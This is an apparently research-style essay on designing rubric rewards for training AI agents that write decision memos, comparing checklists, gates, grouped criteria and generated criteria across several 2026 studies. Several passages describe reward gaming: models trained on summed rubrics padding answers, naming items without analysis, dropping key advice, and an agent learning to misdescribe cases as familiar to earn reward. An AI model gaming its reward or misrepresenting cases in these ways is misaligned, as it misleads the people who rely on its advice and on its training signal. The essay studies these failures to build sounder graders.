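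In one of the assignments, a client asks whether to sell a condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Both dates qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but the client will lose it if the sale slips past August 2027. OpenAI's Astra left out this deadline in all five attempts, while Claude Opus included it in all five. This is a single example that the company chose to publish, but it shows that a strong recent model can answer the client's question correctly and still miss an important related issue.

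An agent can also mention the real problem without basing its advice on it. *XYBench*, which the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, contains 8,115 questions in which the user asks for help with the wrong solution. For example, someone asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off cupcakes, but it slides because the cupcakes are too warm. A model wrote 6,272 of the questions from how-to guides, and most of the others come from the programming forum Stack Overflow. On the Stack Overflow questions, GPT-5 mentioned a fix for the underlying problem in 71 percent of its answers, compared with 67 percent for the top human answers. But GPT-5 focused on that problem in only 41 percent of its answers, compared with 55 percent for the human answers.

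If a criterion requires only that a memo mention the buyer's motives, a valuation with one sentence about them would pass. Checking whether the recommendation depends on those motives is a better test but harder to grade. When Ai2 compared its model grader with two human reviewers, they agreed at least 97.5 percent of the time on whether an answer contained a solution, but only 74 to 80 percent of the time on what the answer focused on.

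### Why a good grader may choose the wrong checklist

KWBench's grader never has to identify the decision type, because Maloo did that when writing the criteria. The grader, Gemini 3 Flash, sees one response and one criterion at a time. When Maloo tested the same model as an agent, it passed only 13.5 percent of the tasks. It may still grade responses well, since it can learn from a criterion about the buyer's motives what to look for. To choose the right checklist, it would have to notice those motives without that help. A developer should therefore test a grader separately on this choice, with case files whose decision type experts have already agreed on.

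A developer testing the agent's choice of decision type should ask for it after the agent has written the memo. Asking beforehand may prompt the agent to think about the other party. That could be useful in practice, but the test then can't show whether the agent would have done so unprompted.

### Whether different decisions need different criteria

Choosing the wrong checklist does much harm only if different types of decision need different criteria. *ForeSci*, from June 2026, gives some evidence on this from decisions about AI research. Its 500 tasks are split equally among four families: finding the bottleneck holding back a research area, forecasting which direction will gain momentum, ranking options for a research plan, and choosing where to submit a paper.

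Three people rated each of 1,200 answers on how willing a skeptical reviewer would be to adopt its decision. The researchers then built a separate statistical model for each family to predict the ratings from features of the answer. The four models use 38 features in total. In the table below, the diagonal shows how many features each family uses, and the other cells show how many each pair shares:

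| | Bottleneck | Forecast | Plan | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Forecast | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan | 2 | 1 | 19 | 7 |
| Venue | 2 | 2 | 7 | 19 |

No feature appears in all four models, and 25 of the 38 features appear in only one. For example, the depth of the causal explanation helps predict ratings for bottlenecks and forecasts, while a condition that would change the decision is a feature only in the models for plans and venues.

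This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose each family's features themselves, so a feature missing from one model might still matter for that family. They did not report how well one family's model predicts ratings in another. Some differences just reflect the assignment, since only an answer about venues can compare venues. The ratings also measure persuasiveness, which may differ from decision quality. Across 10,000 answers, predicted persuasiveness correlated only weakly (0.089) with how closely the answer matched later developments, although a well-made forecast can still turn out wrong.

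Agents' mistakes also differed by family. On bottleneck tasks, they sometimes mistook a symptom for the root cause. On planning tasks, they treated evidence that a method works as evidence that it was the best next investment. One agent ranked work on evaluation last because the tools were immature, while the reference answer ranked it first because the lack of mature tools was holding the field back.

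The researchers wrote a separate check for each family, which the agents applied before giving their final answers. On 105 new tasks per family, the average departure from the reference decision fell by 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 3, and agreement with later developments rose by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The improvements are small but statistically clear. But the researchers did not try one family's check on another family, or a single general check on all four, so the experiment doesn't show that the checks had to differ.

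### Letting the grader answer "not applicable"

A grader that has to pick one of the existing checklists will do so even when none of them fits. To avoid this, the developer can allow a verdict of "not applicable":

1. The author of each checklist states which decisions it covers, using features such as whether the decision repeats and whether another party acts strategically.
2. The grader reads the original case file and records these features, citing a passage for each.
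3. If the features match a checklist, the grader uses it for every memo on that case. Otherwise, it answers "not applicable" and names the feature that doesn't match.
4. During training, the developer withholds the reward from all memos on an unmatched case. When a real decision depends on the memo, an expert judges it instead.
5. An expert checks the verdict and either names a suitable checklist or confirms that none exists.
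6. The developer records how often the grader gives this verdict and keeps the confirmed cases. When several share the same features, someone uses part of them to write a new checklist and the rest to test it.

For the company sale, the grader would cite the deadline and exclusivity as evidence of a strategic counterparty. The capital-investment checklist doesn't cover decisions that involve one, so the verdict would be "not applicable". None of the studies above tested this procedure. It can miss a new type of decision whose unusual feature isn't on the list, so experts should also check a random sample of the cases that seemed to match. Another option for an unmatched case is to write criteria for that decision alone.

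Withholding the reward means leaving the whole group of memos out of the training update. Giving only some of them a reward of zero would teach the agent to avoid whatever led to the verdict.

The grader can also mark individual criteria as not applicable and leave them out of the score, but it should again decide this from the case file, because otherwise a memo can gain from the omissions that the criteria should detect. If the grader instead relies on memo A, finds nothing about a negotiation and drops the three criteria about the buyer, memo A's score rises from 8/12 to 8/9, or 0.89, which beats memo B's 0.75.

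Using several models to look for mismatches could help. In KWBench, the two best models passed 82 tasks between them, but both passed only 26 of these. The top eight together passed 113, compared with 61 for the best model alone. Maloo concludes that developers should send different tasks to different models, but to get the full benefit they would have to know in advance which model will succeed. Referring a case to an expert is easier, because an objection from any one model is enough to trigger it. However, more models will also raise more false alarms.

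### What the verdict costs

False alarms can take up most of the experts' time, because new decision types are usually rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are of a new type and the grader detects 40 of them. The workload then depends on how often it also flags familiar decisions:

| Familiar decisions flagged | Cases sent to experts | Share that are really new | Expert time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
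| 2% | 59 | 68% | 29.5 hours |
| 10% | 135 | 30% | 67.5 hours |
| 30% | 325 | 12% | 162.5 hours |

In every row, ten new decisions still receive the wrong checklist. If the experts can't review every flagged case, they should start with decisions that are important and hard to undo, and check a random sample of the rest.

A grader that overuses the "not applicable" verdict also reduces what the agent can learn. If it tends to give that verdict to difficult cases, the agent will train mainly on easy ones. To measure overuse, the developer can remove one checklist and give the grader some cases which that checklist covered and some which the remaining checklists cover. The grader should return "not applicable" for the first group and choose a specific checklist for the second. A high overall rate of "not applicable" verdicts isn't necessarily a fault, since the agent may be receiving more unfamiliar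 decisions.

The agent may also learn to present decisions as familiar. Suppose the grader relies on the agent's summary of the case and gives no reward when the case matches no checklist. If a buyer makes an offer with a deadline, a summary that describes it as a request for a valuation earns a reward, while one that mentions the deadline does not. Training would favor the first summary even if the agent never intended to mislead anyone. Rewarding unmatched cases would instead encourage the agent to make ordinary decisions look unusual.

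Using the original documents removes much of this problem, unless the agent collects them itself. If the agent never looks into the buyer, the grader may find no sign of a strategic counterparty, so the grader needs its own access to the sources. The developer can also keep a fixed set of cases that experts have confirmed as new and have the agent work through them at intervals during training. If the grader answers "not applicable" less and less often on these cases, while the grader and its instructions stay the same, the agent is probably making the cases look familiar.

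## Combining general criteria with type-specific ones

A grader that finds no matching checklist has to leave the decision ungraded or pass it to an expert. With a layered rubric, the grader can still apply the general criteria, which cover every decision. The rubric also has more specific criteria for each decision type and, below those, criteria about the details of a single decision.

For the company sale, a general criterion could be "Addresses the right problem", a type-specific one "Explains what the other party's terms suggest about its aims", and one specific to this sale "Explains why the buyer wants an answer within 48 hours".

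### When a lower layer is missing

Without the bottom layer, the grader has to judge from the case file whether the memo's explanation of the terms is plausible, which anyone who understands negotiations can do. If the middle layer is also missing, the top layer protects against unforeseen decision types only as far as the grader's own knowledge goes, because a grader who sees a valuation will pass both memos.

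The middle layer would be long if it had a separate list for every decision type, because the six features that distinguish the types allow 64 combinations even if each is only a yes or no. It is less work to write one set of criteria per feature and give each decision the sets that apply. But features can interact, so someone still has to check the common combinations. For example, waiting is often sensible when a choice is hard to undo, but a buyer may withdraw the offer in the meantime.

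*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) layers the instructions for a model that writes rubrics. A shared template explains what makes any criterion useful. For example, a criterion should still distinguish between responses when all of them are acceptable. A classifier then labels the task, and the label determines which task-specific module goes into the template. If the classifier mistakes the offer for a valuation, the model will receive the wrong module and may write a well-constructed rubric that addresses the wrong problem.

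### Sums, gates and all-must-hold groups

The developer also has to decide how the criteria combine into a score. In a weighted sum, points from any layer can make up for a failure in another. A gate prevents this, because a response must meet it before any other criterion earns credit. KWBench's mandatory criteria work this way. If $S$ is the weighted sum and $g$ is 1 when the response passes the gate and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

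$$R=g\times S$$

Suppose the developer keeps the ten-item checklist for capital investments and adds a gate requiring the memo to say what the buyer's terms reveal. Memo A falls from 0.9 to 0, and memo B keeps its 0.6. In a group of three copies of memo A and one of memo B, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation about 0.26, so GRPO gives

$$\text{advantage of A}=\frac{0-0.15}{0.26}\approx-0.58\qquad\text{advantage of B}=\frac{0.6-0.15}{0.26}\approx+1.73$$

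Without the gate, the advantages were +0.58 and −1.73. Adding this one requirement reverses the direction of training, even though the checklist still gives valuation too much weight.

Someone had to know that this type of decision needs this gate, and whoever wrote the capital-investment checklist did not. Applying the gate to every decision would not solve the problem, because a good memo about buying a machine at a list price has no terms to interpret and would score zero.

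Gates also make grading mistakes more harmful. Suppose one copy of memo A adds "The deadline suggests that the buyer is keen" and a lenient grader passes it. It scores 0.9 again, and its advantage is +1.35, compared with +0.58 for memo B. If no memo in the group passes, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing. A developer should therefore add gates before training has made memos like B rare.

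Some designs are less severe. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores each criterion from 0 to 1 and cancels the reward if a response scores below 0.5 on one essential criterion or only partly meets two. A response can fall slightly short on one essential criterion and keep its other credit. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, penalizes a broken strict criterion only within its group of criteria. It weights each group according to the kind of task, and a weight of zero switches the group off. For the company sale, a developer could switch off the commitment group, because the name of the person responsible and the timetable both fit that decision badly.

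*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) gives the full reward to any response that meets all the factual criteria, even if its reasoning departs from the steps in the rubric. This is roughly the opposite of gating. It makes sense for problems with a known answer, but most decisions don't have one.

An all-must-hold group lies between a sum and a gate. The developer divides the criteria into groups, and a group earns its combined weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. With positive weights and groups $I_1,\dots,I_K$,

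$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}c_i}{\sum_k W_k},\qquad W_k=\sum_{i\in I_k}w_i$$

Rewarding a group of criteria only when the agent meets all of them favors completing one group over meeting the easy criteria in several. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria and the agent meets each independently. If it meets each of the other two half the time, improving on the third raises the expected reward by three quarters as much as it would under a sum. If it meets each of the other two 90 percent of the time, the same improvement raises the expected reward by 2.4 times as much as it would under a sum.

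The ten criteria already have natural groups, namely the six elements. If the three criteria about the buyer join them, the meaning of the terms belongs with the frame, and the extension and the other buyers belong with alternatives:

| Criteria | A, summed | B, summed | A, grouped | B, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Original ten and three about the buyer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
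| The same, without criterion 7 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Grouping the original ten criteria slightly worsens memo B's result, because the memo misses something in three of the six groups. Once the list includes the buyer, grouping breaks the tie in memo B's favor and then doubles its lead.

### Regrouping medical criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the most thorough test of grouping and introduces a method called ProRubric. Before training, a model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each medical question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. It rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, stating what makes the response fail that stage whatever else it contains. During training, the grader gives one verdict per group.

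The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each of several rewards. In the table, the rubric score covers the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness covers the physicians' held-out criteria.

| Reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with critical criteria counting three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 |
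| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the summed score, or about a third. This is good evidence that how criteria are combined matters in itself. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria had no effect, presumably because the agent could still make up the points on other criteria.

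It is less clear that all-or-nothing scoring is the reason. A grader that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. The paper doesn't claim that requiring every criterion to be met is better. Under all three methods, no single criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward. With only one group, though, all the responses got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets that GRPO compared, which left the model less to learn from.

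ProRubric also remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. A larger model showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum and 45.8 after training with ProRubric. According to the paper, this happens because the group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the score. Responses averaged 9,800 characters with ProRubric, compared with 11,700 under the sum and 3,000 before training. Two judges who saw no rubric disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model to ProRubric in 33 percent of pairs with a clear winner and the other in 80 percent.

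The decline took longer, giving a developer more time to notice it. In a repeat of the training, appropriateness after 50 steps was 50.3 with ProRubric and 35.9 with the sum.

Reinforcement learning may not be the best use of such a rubric. When the researchers instead trained the same model to imitate existing responses, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the rubric score was about the same as ProRubric's. The two results are not directly comparable, because the model did not write the examples it imitated. Imitation also lowered the larger model's score on a science test by 12 points.

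### What the rewards pay for

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
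| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the summed reward, an answer can score higher by dropping its most important advice and naming one more item. With grouping, naming another item no longer raises the score, but none of the rewards strongly penalizes dropping the key advice. Even with ProRubric, deleting it lowers the score by 2.2 points, the same amount that naming an item adds.

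Needless tests are penalized mainly because of the failure clauses. No criterion on the original lists ruled out such tests, so grouping those criteria could do little about them. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, but results varied by about that much between training runs.

A failure clause can also give a minor point too much weight. One question in the paper comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric condensed its 32 criteria into four groups, and the group for recognizing an emergency counts for a quarter of the score. A response fails that group if it doesn't recommend urgent care or if it leaves out advice about not eating or drinking. A response that sends the patient straight to hospital could therefore lose a quarter of its score for omitting that advice. A decision checklist would run the same risk. For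 the company sale, "Fails if it takes the buyer's terms as given" would be a good clause, but "Fails if it does not ask for an extension" would be too strict.

### Where the pattern differs

To compare fields, the researchers scored 200 responses in each on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out padding. The table gives the change from the untrained model:

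| Field | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The paper attributes the large fall in medicine to criteria that a response can meet just by mentioning something. Science criteria more often require a derivation, and naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Scores in science still fell, because correct but unrequested material earned points. Word-for-word grouping recovered at most 3.2 points in science, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewriting mattered too. The paper has no settled explanation for the improvement in writing.

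ProRubric scored slightly lower than the sum on research questions that call for a complete survey, 61.1 to 62.9. This drawback matters less for decisions, which seldom need everything listed. It is hard to say which field decision checklists resemble most, because a criterion like "Names the discount rate" is easy to satisfy with a mention, as in medicine, but a ten-item checklist is closer in length to the science rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria, than to the others, which averaged 27 to 32. The fields differed in both their rubrics and their tasks, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

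### Aggregation or missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues, who had found the same reversal in medicine, blamed rubrics that say too little about what to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the criteria is the weak point and that the medical criteria are not to blame. But an experiment in its appendix supports both explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every list, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking:

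| Reward | Appropriateness without the new criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as the 8.9 from regrouping. Doing both helped more than doing either alone, so neither explanation is sufficient. Even with both changes, appropriateness was still 11 points below the untrained model's.

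The new criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so the gain from adding it may be somewhat inflated. It was left out of ProRubric for that reason. It also made up a fifth of the total weight for a question with four groups. That large weight may be why it helped while the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to long rubrics did not, although the two experiments used different measures.

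The right repair depends on whether the checklist already contains what the bad responses lack. Medical rubrics often include the urgent referral, but because the scores are summed, a response can bury or omit it and make up the points elsewhere. Grouping the criteria or adding a gate is a reasonable repair. The capital-investment checklist contains nothing about the buyer, so the developer has to add that criterion first. Regrouping before then only increases memo A's lead.

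### Layers of written principles

The principles a model uses to write criteria can also be layered. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) call a set of such principles a meta-rubric. A judge model uses it to write the criteria, set their weights and choose which failures are unacceptable, not to grade responses directly. A general meta-rubric covers all requests, a domain meta-rubric adds principles for a field, and the judge writes new criteria for each pair of responses as the bottom layer.

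The judge first states what would be unacceptable in a response to the request. It then lists one to five decisive differences between the two responses, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores each from −2 to 2 according to which response does better. If a response commits an unacceptable failure, that criterion instead scores 100 points against it. With five equally weighted criteria, this contributes 20 points to the average, while the other four contribute at most 1.6 combined, so the criterion works much like a pass/fail test.

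An automated search improves the general layer:

1. The search starts from an expert's version and keeps the four best versions at each round.
2. An editing model produces 32 variants by adding, deleting or changing principles.
3. A judge applies each variant to about 2,000 pairs of responses that people have already compared. The variant's score is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with them.
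4. The four best variants go into the next round, and the editing model trains only on the edits that produced them.

The editing model is given the scores but not the pairs, which makes it harder to tailor principles to particular examples. This search is too expensive to repeat for every field, so people study the judge's mistakes and approve changes to the domain layer by hand.

The table shows how often the judge agreed with the reference preferences on RewardBench 2, a broad test of such judges, and on about 1,200 comparisons by Chinese-speaking users:

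| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No domain layer | not reported | 80.9% |
| Differences not listed first | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written from the request alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Expert's original general layer | 85.4% | 74.6% |

Most of the benefit came from improving the general principles and from looking at the responses before writing criteria. The domain layer added 1.4 points, or about 17 comparisons, and Jia and colleagues saw no benefit from it on three tests with more objective standards. These results weakly support a middle layer. But their domains are subjects such as creative writing and medicine, and a layer based on whether someone is acting strategically might add more or less.

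When used as a training reward, the system compares each response with one picked at random from the same group. The model trained this way averaged 71.3 on five public tests. Training with a conventional learned reward gave 68.4, and applying the same principles to one response at a time gave 69.4. The experiment used only one model, and none of the tests concerned decisions.

In the company sale, a judge comparing the memos would notice memo B's point about the deadline and could write a criterion for it, even if no one had foreseen the offer. The judge would still have to recognize that the point improves the advice. The published summary of the general meta-rubric has principles about the user's hidden motives but none about other parties' hidden motives. The search was also unlikely to find such a principle unless it helped on the 2,000 pairs. If every memo in the group is like memo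 A, comparing them will not reveal what they all lack.

### Splitting general criteria into finer ones

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, start with general criteria and let sample responses determine where more detail is needed. Their method is called Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

1. A model reads the request and eight sample responses and writes an initial list.
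2. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model proposes two finer ones.
3. Filters reject proposals that repeat or contradict the list, and those that favor a weak model's responses over a strong model's.
4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the main experiments.
5. The final weights reduce the influence of criteria that tend to agree with one another.

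The last step comes from a bound on how often the rubric picks the worse of two responses. Let $\mu_k$ be how strongly criterion $k$ points towards the better response, and let $\Sigma$ describe how the criteria's errors vary together. Under the paper's assumptions,

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le\exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}\right)$$

If $m$ criteria are equally informative and equally weighted, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the bound is the same as for $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. With $\rho=0.2$, 7 criteria are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, 20 are equivalent to 4.2, and no number of criteria is equivalent to more than 5. Adding ever finer criteria about valuation would therefore soon add little. The bound also assumes that every $\mu_k$ is positive, but a misfit criterion can have a negative $\mu_k$.

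On 350 difficult pairs, GPT-4o, an older model, picked the better response 55.6 percent of the time with no rubric. Its accuracy was 42.9 percent with rubrics written from the request alone, 66.8 percent with rubrics written using sample responses, and 73.3 percent with the full method. The method needs samples that include ideas the model writing the criteria would not have thought of. Accuracy reached 73.3 percent when half the samples came from Gemini, but only 62.3 percent when they all came from GPT-4o, which also wrote the criteria.

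Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics in training. On a test of general assistant tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 before training, 79.2 after training with ordinary model-written rubrics, and 82.8 after training with theirs.

If the eight samples are memos about the company sale and memos like B are already rare, all eight may be like memo A, and the model will probably split "Compares three options" into finer points about valuation. The filter against weak models could also do harm by discarding a criterion about the deadline if the strong model writes polished valuations and the weak one suggests asking for more time. Shen and colleagues advise replacing the filter or turning it off where people may prefer a cautious or brief response.

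Splitting criteria can even lose a requirement. In one of the paper's examples, the request is for a sales email that is as short as possible and focuses on the money the customer will make. The initial seven criteria included a 100-word limit and a ban on implementation details. The final 30 criteria replace the word limit with a vague item about concise language and reward case studies, statistics, the steps of the service and the technologies used, so an email that met them all could hardly be short.

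### Which gaps layering closes

Layering works well for a known type of decision. The middle layer adds criteria that the general elements leave out and can turn off those that don't apply. Gates and groups keep easily earned points from hiding a serious omission, but only if the list contains the relevant criterion.

Much of the problem remains for an unfamiliar type, because someone still has to recognize the type, choose its gates and write general principles that cover it. This can be easier than writing criteria for each type, since one well-chosen general criterion covers many types. "Identifies who else can affect the result and what they want" applies to almost any decision, and someone who had never seen a company sale could write it. But it wouldn't help with a feature that nobody has thought to list.

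A developer can test how well the general criteria work without a type-specific checklist by removing the checklist for a held-out decision type and comparing the resulting ranking of memos with that of experts. If agreement on pairs of memos falls from 80 percent to 55 percent, the general criteria are little better than a coin toss. They are then a poor substitute for a missing checklist, and it is safer to leave decisions that match no checklist out of training.

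## Writing new criteria for each decision

When a decision matches no checklist, a developer can have a model write criteria for that decision alone. ADARUBRIC did this for each type of task, while the methods below start again for every case. Most of them follow these steps:

1. A model reads the request and the case file, and sometimes a sample response.
2. It proposes criteria, often in several passes.
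3. A program or a model removes duplicates.
4. If the list is too long, a ranking or a test determines which criteria to keep.
5. A grader checks every memo on that case against the final list.

For the company sale, a model could read the terms on the day they arrived and write the criterion "Explains why the buyer wants an answer within 48 hours."

As with a fixed checklist, all memos on a case should be judged against the same list of criteria. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the method, found that a judge usually did better when it wrote the criteria once per request than when it wrote new ones for each response. The criteria still varied from run to run, so a developer should save the list and reuse it throughout training.

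### A theorem about fixed criteria

Gupta and colleagues support their method with a theorem about fixed lists. Take any finite set of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each of which assigns a number to a decision $x$ and a response $y$. Then there is some true reward $R$, which varies between responses, such that

$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\beta}\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\operatorname{Var}(R)$$

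The right-hand side is the error from predicting the average of $R$ for every response. No weighted sum of the criteria predicts this reward better than a constant does.

The proof treats the criteria as vectors. Subtract each criterion's average to get $\tilde c_i$, and call two functions orthogonal if the average of their product is zero. The $n$ centered criteria span at most $n$ dimensions. If there are at least $n+2$ different pairs of decision and response, some nonzero $R$ with an average of zero is orthogonal to all of them. The cross terms in the squared error then vanish:

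$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\operatorname{Var}(R)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde c_i\Big)^2\Big]+\beta^2$$

Giving weight to the criteria can only add to the error.

Suppose there are three equally likely memos with true qualities 0, 1 and −1, and the only criterion is "Names the discount rate", which only the first memo meets. The average quality is 0 both among memos that meet the criterion and among those that don't, so the criterion doesn't help predict quality.

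The theorem is correct, but it shows only that such a reward exists. The proof constructs $R$ from whatever the criteria miss and gives no reason to think that decision quality is such a reward. If even one criterion on a list correlates with true quality, a weighted sum predicts it better than a constant does. A different list would also have a different $R$. For any given reward, the reward itself is a criterion that predicts it perfectly, so a grader who could judge "This is a good decision" without error would need no other item.

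The theorem also applies to generated criteria. Suppose a model writes ten criteria for each decision, and let $g_j(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ meets the $j$-th criterion written for decision $x$. The wording changes with $x$, but $g_j$ is still a function of the decision and the response, so the theorem applies to $g_1,\dots,g_{10}$ just as it does to ten fixed criteria. If the weights change with the decision too, the final score is still one function of $x$ and $y$, and the theorem applies with $n=1$.

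Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model can avoid the problem if it keeps adding criteria as new tasks arrive. They call this an informal conjecture, and their proof sketch assumes that the model searches widely enough to find criteria related to the new reward, which may not happen in practice. A second theorem in the paper, that relevant criteria predict better than a mix of relevant and irrelevant ones, also assumes that the generated criteria are relevant.

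So the case for generated criteria has to come from experiments, and those in *CARMO* used models that are now several generations old. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 93.3 percent of the time with generated criteria, 91.4 percent with the prompt from an earlier rubric-based system, and 88.5 percent with a general judging prompt. But on a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4 did worse with generated criteria (78.0 percent) than with a simple prompt (80.2 percent).

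### Finding criteria in due-diligence documents

The evidence closest to the company sale comes from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and analysts make before a deal. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, took 20 tasks from a public collection of legal work, each with source documents and an expert-written rubric. They developed their method on 16 tasks and held out the other four, which had 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria each.

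The same model first proposes criteria freely from the documents, in four separate runs. It then goes through the contracts provision by provision, follows each name across the documents, and checks, for each stated fact, whether the analysis should reflect it. Finally, it adds missing figures, dates and clause numbers to the criteria it has written.

For each held-out task, this produced a pool of 336 to 478 candidate criteria, which covered 87.6% of the expert criteria on average. When averaged over the three kinds of task, coverage was 87.2% for the pool and 78.2% for a single request to the same model. Each new way of searching through provisions, names or facts added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more criteria in the existing ways added at most 1.5. A developer who wants a model to notice the buyer's deadline should therefore have it examine every term of the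 offer instead of asking it the same open question ten times.

A list of 400 criteria is expensive to apply, and in a weighted sum the most repeated topic would dominate. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates without looking at the expert list. For comparison, they also made a selection that used the expert list, at each step adding the candidate that covered the most remaining expert criteria. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows what the pool contains:

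| Criteria kept | Coverage, chosen without the expert list | Coverage, chosen with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

With 60 criteria, the difference is 52.7 percentage points. The model had already written most of what the experts wanted, but the ranking put it too low on the list.

### Why a ranking can discard the decisive criterion

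The ranking scores a candidate $c$ by how closely it resembles its five nearest neighbors in the pool:

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{c'\in N_5(c)}\operatorname{sim}(c,c')$$

Here $N_5(c)$ is the set of those neighbors, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how similar two criteria are in meaning. A requirement that the model has expressed in many ways gets a high score.

Suppose the pool for the company sale contains thirty criteria about valuation and one about how exclusivity weakens the owner's bargaining position. A typical valuation criterion might have similarities of 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80 and 0.79 to its neighbors, for a score of 0.82. The exclusivity criterion has no close neighbors, so its similarities might be 0.45, 0.41, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.36, for a score of 0.40. If the developer keeps thirty criteria, they could all be about valuation and may cover only three or four requirements.

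The criteria a model generates most often are probably the ones most common in its training data. Frequency may be a fair guide to importance in a familiar decision, but the requirement that makes an unfamiliar decision different is likely to be one the model rarely generates.

Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model select criteria in two ways, by judging each candidate separately and by picking a representative from each group of similar candidates. Both methods removed useful rare criteria and lowered F1, a combined measure of coverage and relevance, by 0.098. Dropping the 30 percent of candidates that recurred least raised F1 by 0.066, which shows that removing some weak candidates is easier than finding the best 60. A better selector would consider what each candidate adds to those already chosen.

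The exact size of the gap is uncertain. There were only four held-out tasks, and the model that wrote the criteria also judged whether they matched the experts', with no human checking its judgments. Such judgments depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written medical criteria with experts' criteria, and a stricter prompt lowered the measured agreement from about 0.5 to as low as 0.1. A stricter standard would probably lower the 0.876 as well, but lenient matching is less likely to explain the gap, because both columns of the table use the same matches.

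The results apply only partly to decisions. Many of the expert criteria concern what a report must contain, such as the total value of a contract, rather than whether its advice is sound. The held-out tasks also came from the same kind of work as the development tasks, so they don't test an unfamiliar decision type. In a close look at one development task, 20 percent of the requirements that the pool still missed needed knowledge from outside the documents. Interpreting a 48-hour deadline may also need outside knowledge, since the offer states the deadline but not the reason for it.

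### Asking for criteria from several points of view

Multi-Role Rubric Generation, the method in *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), varies the point of view instead of the part of the documents. A model reads the request and a sample response five times, as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, it writes a few yes-or-no criteria and weights them from 1 to 3. The method then removes exact duplicates and combines the remaining criteria into one list.

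One request in the paper asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A single evaluator wrote criteria such as listing all the companies and describing each one's strategy. The five roles together added that the response should acknowledge that covering every company is impractical and limit its scope. Reading the request literally was a poor guide to a good answer, as it also is when an owner asks only whether a price is fair.

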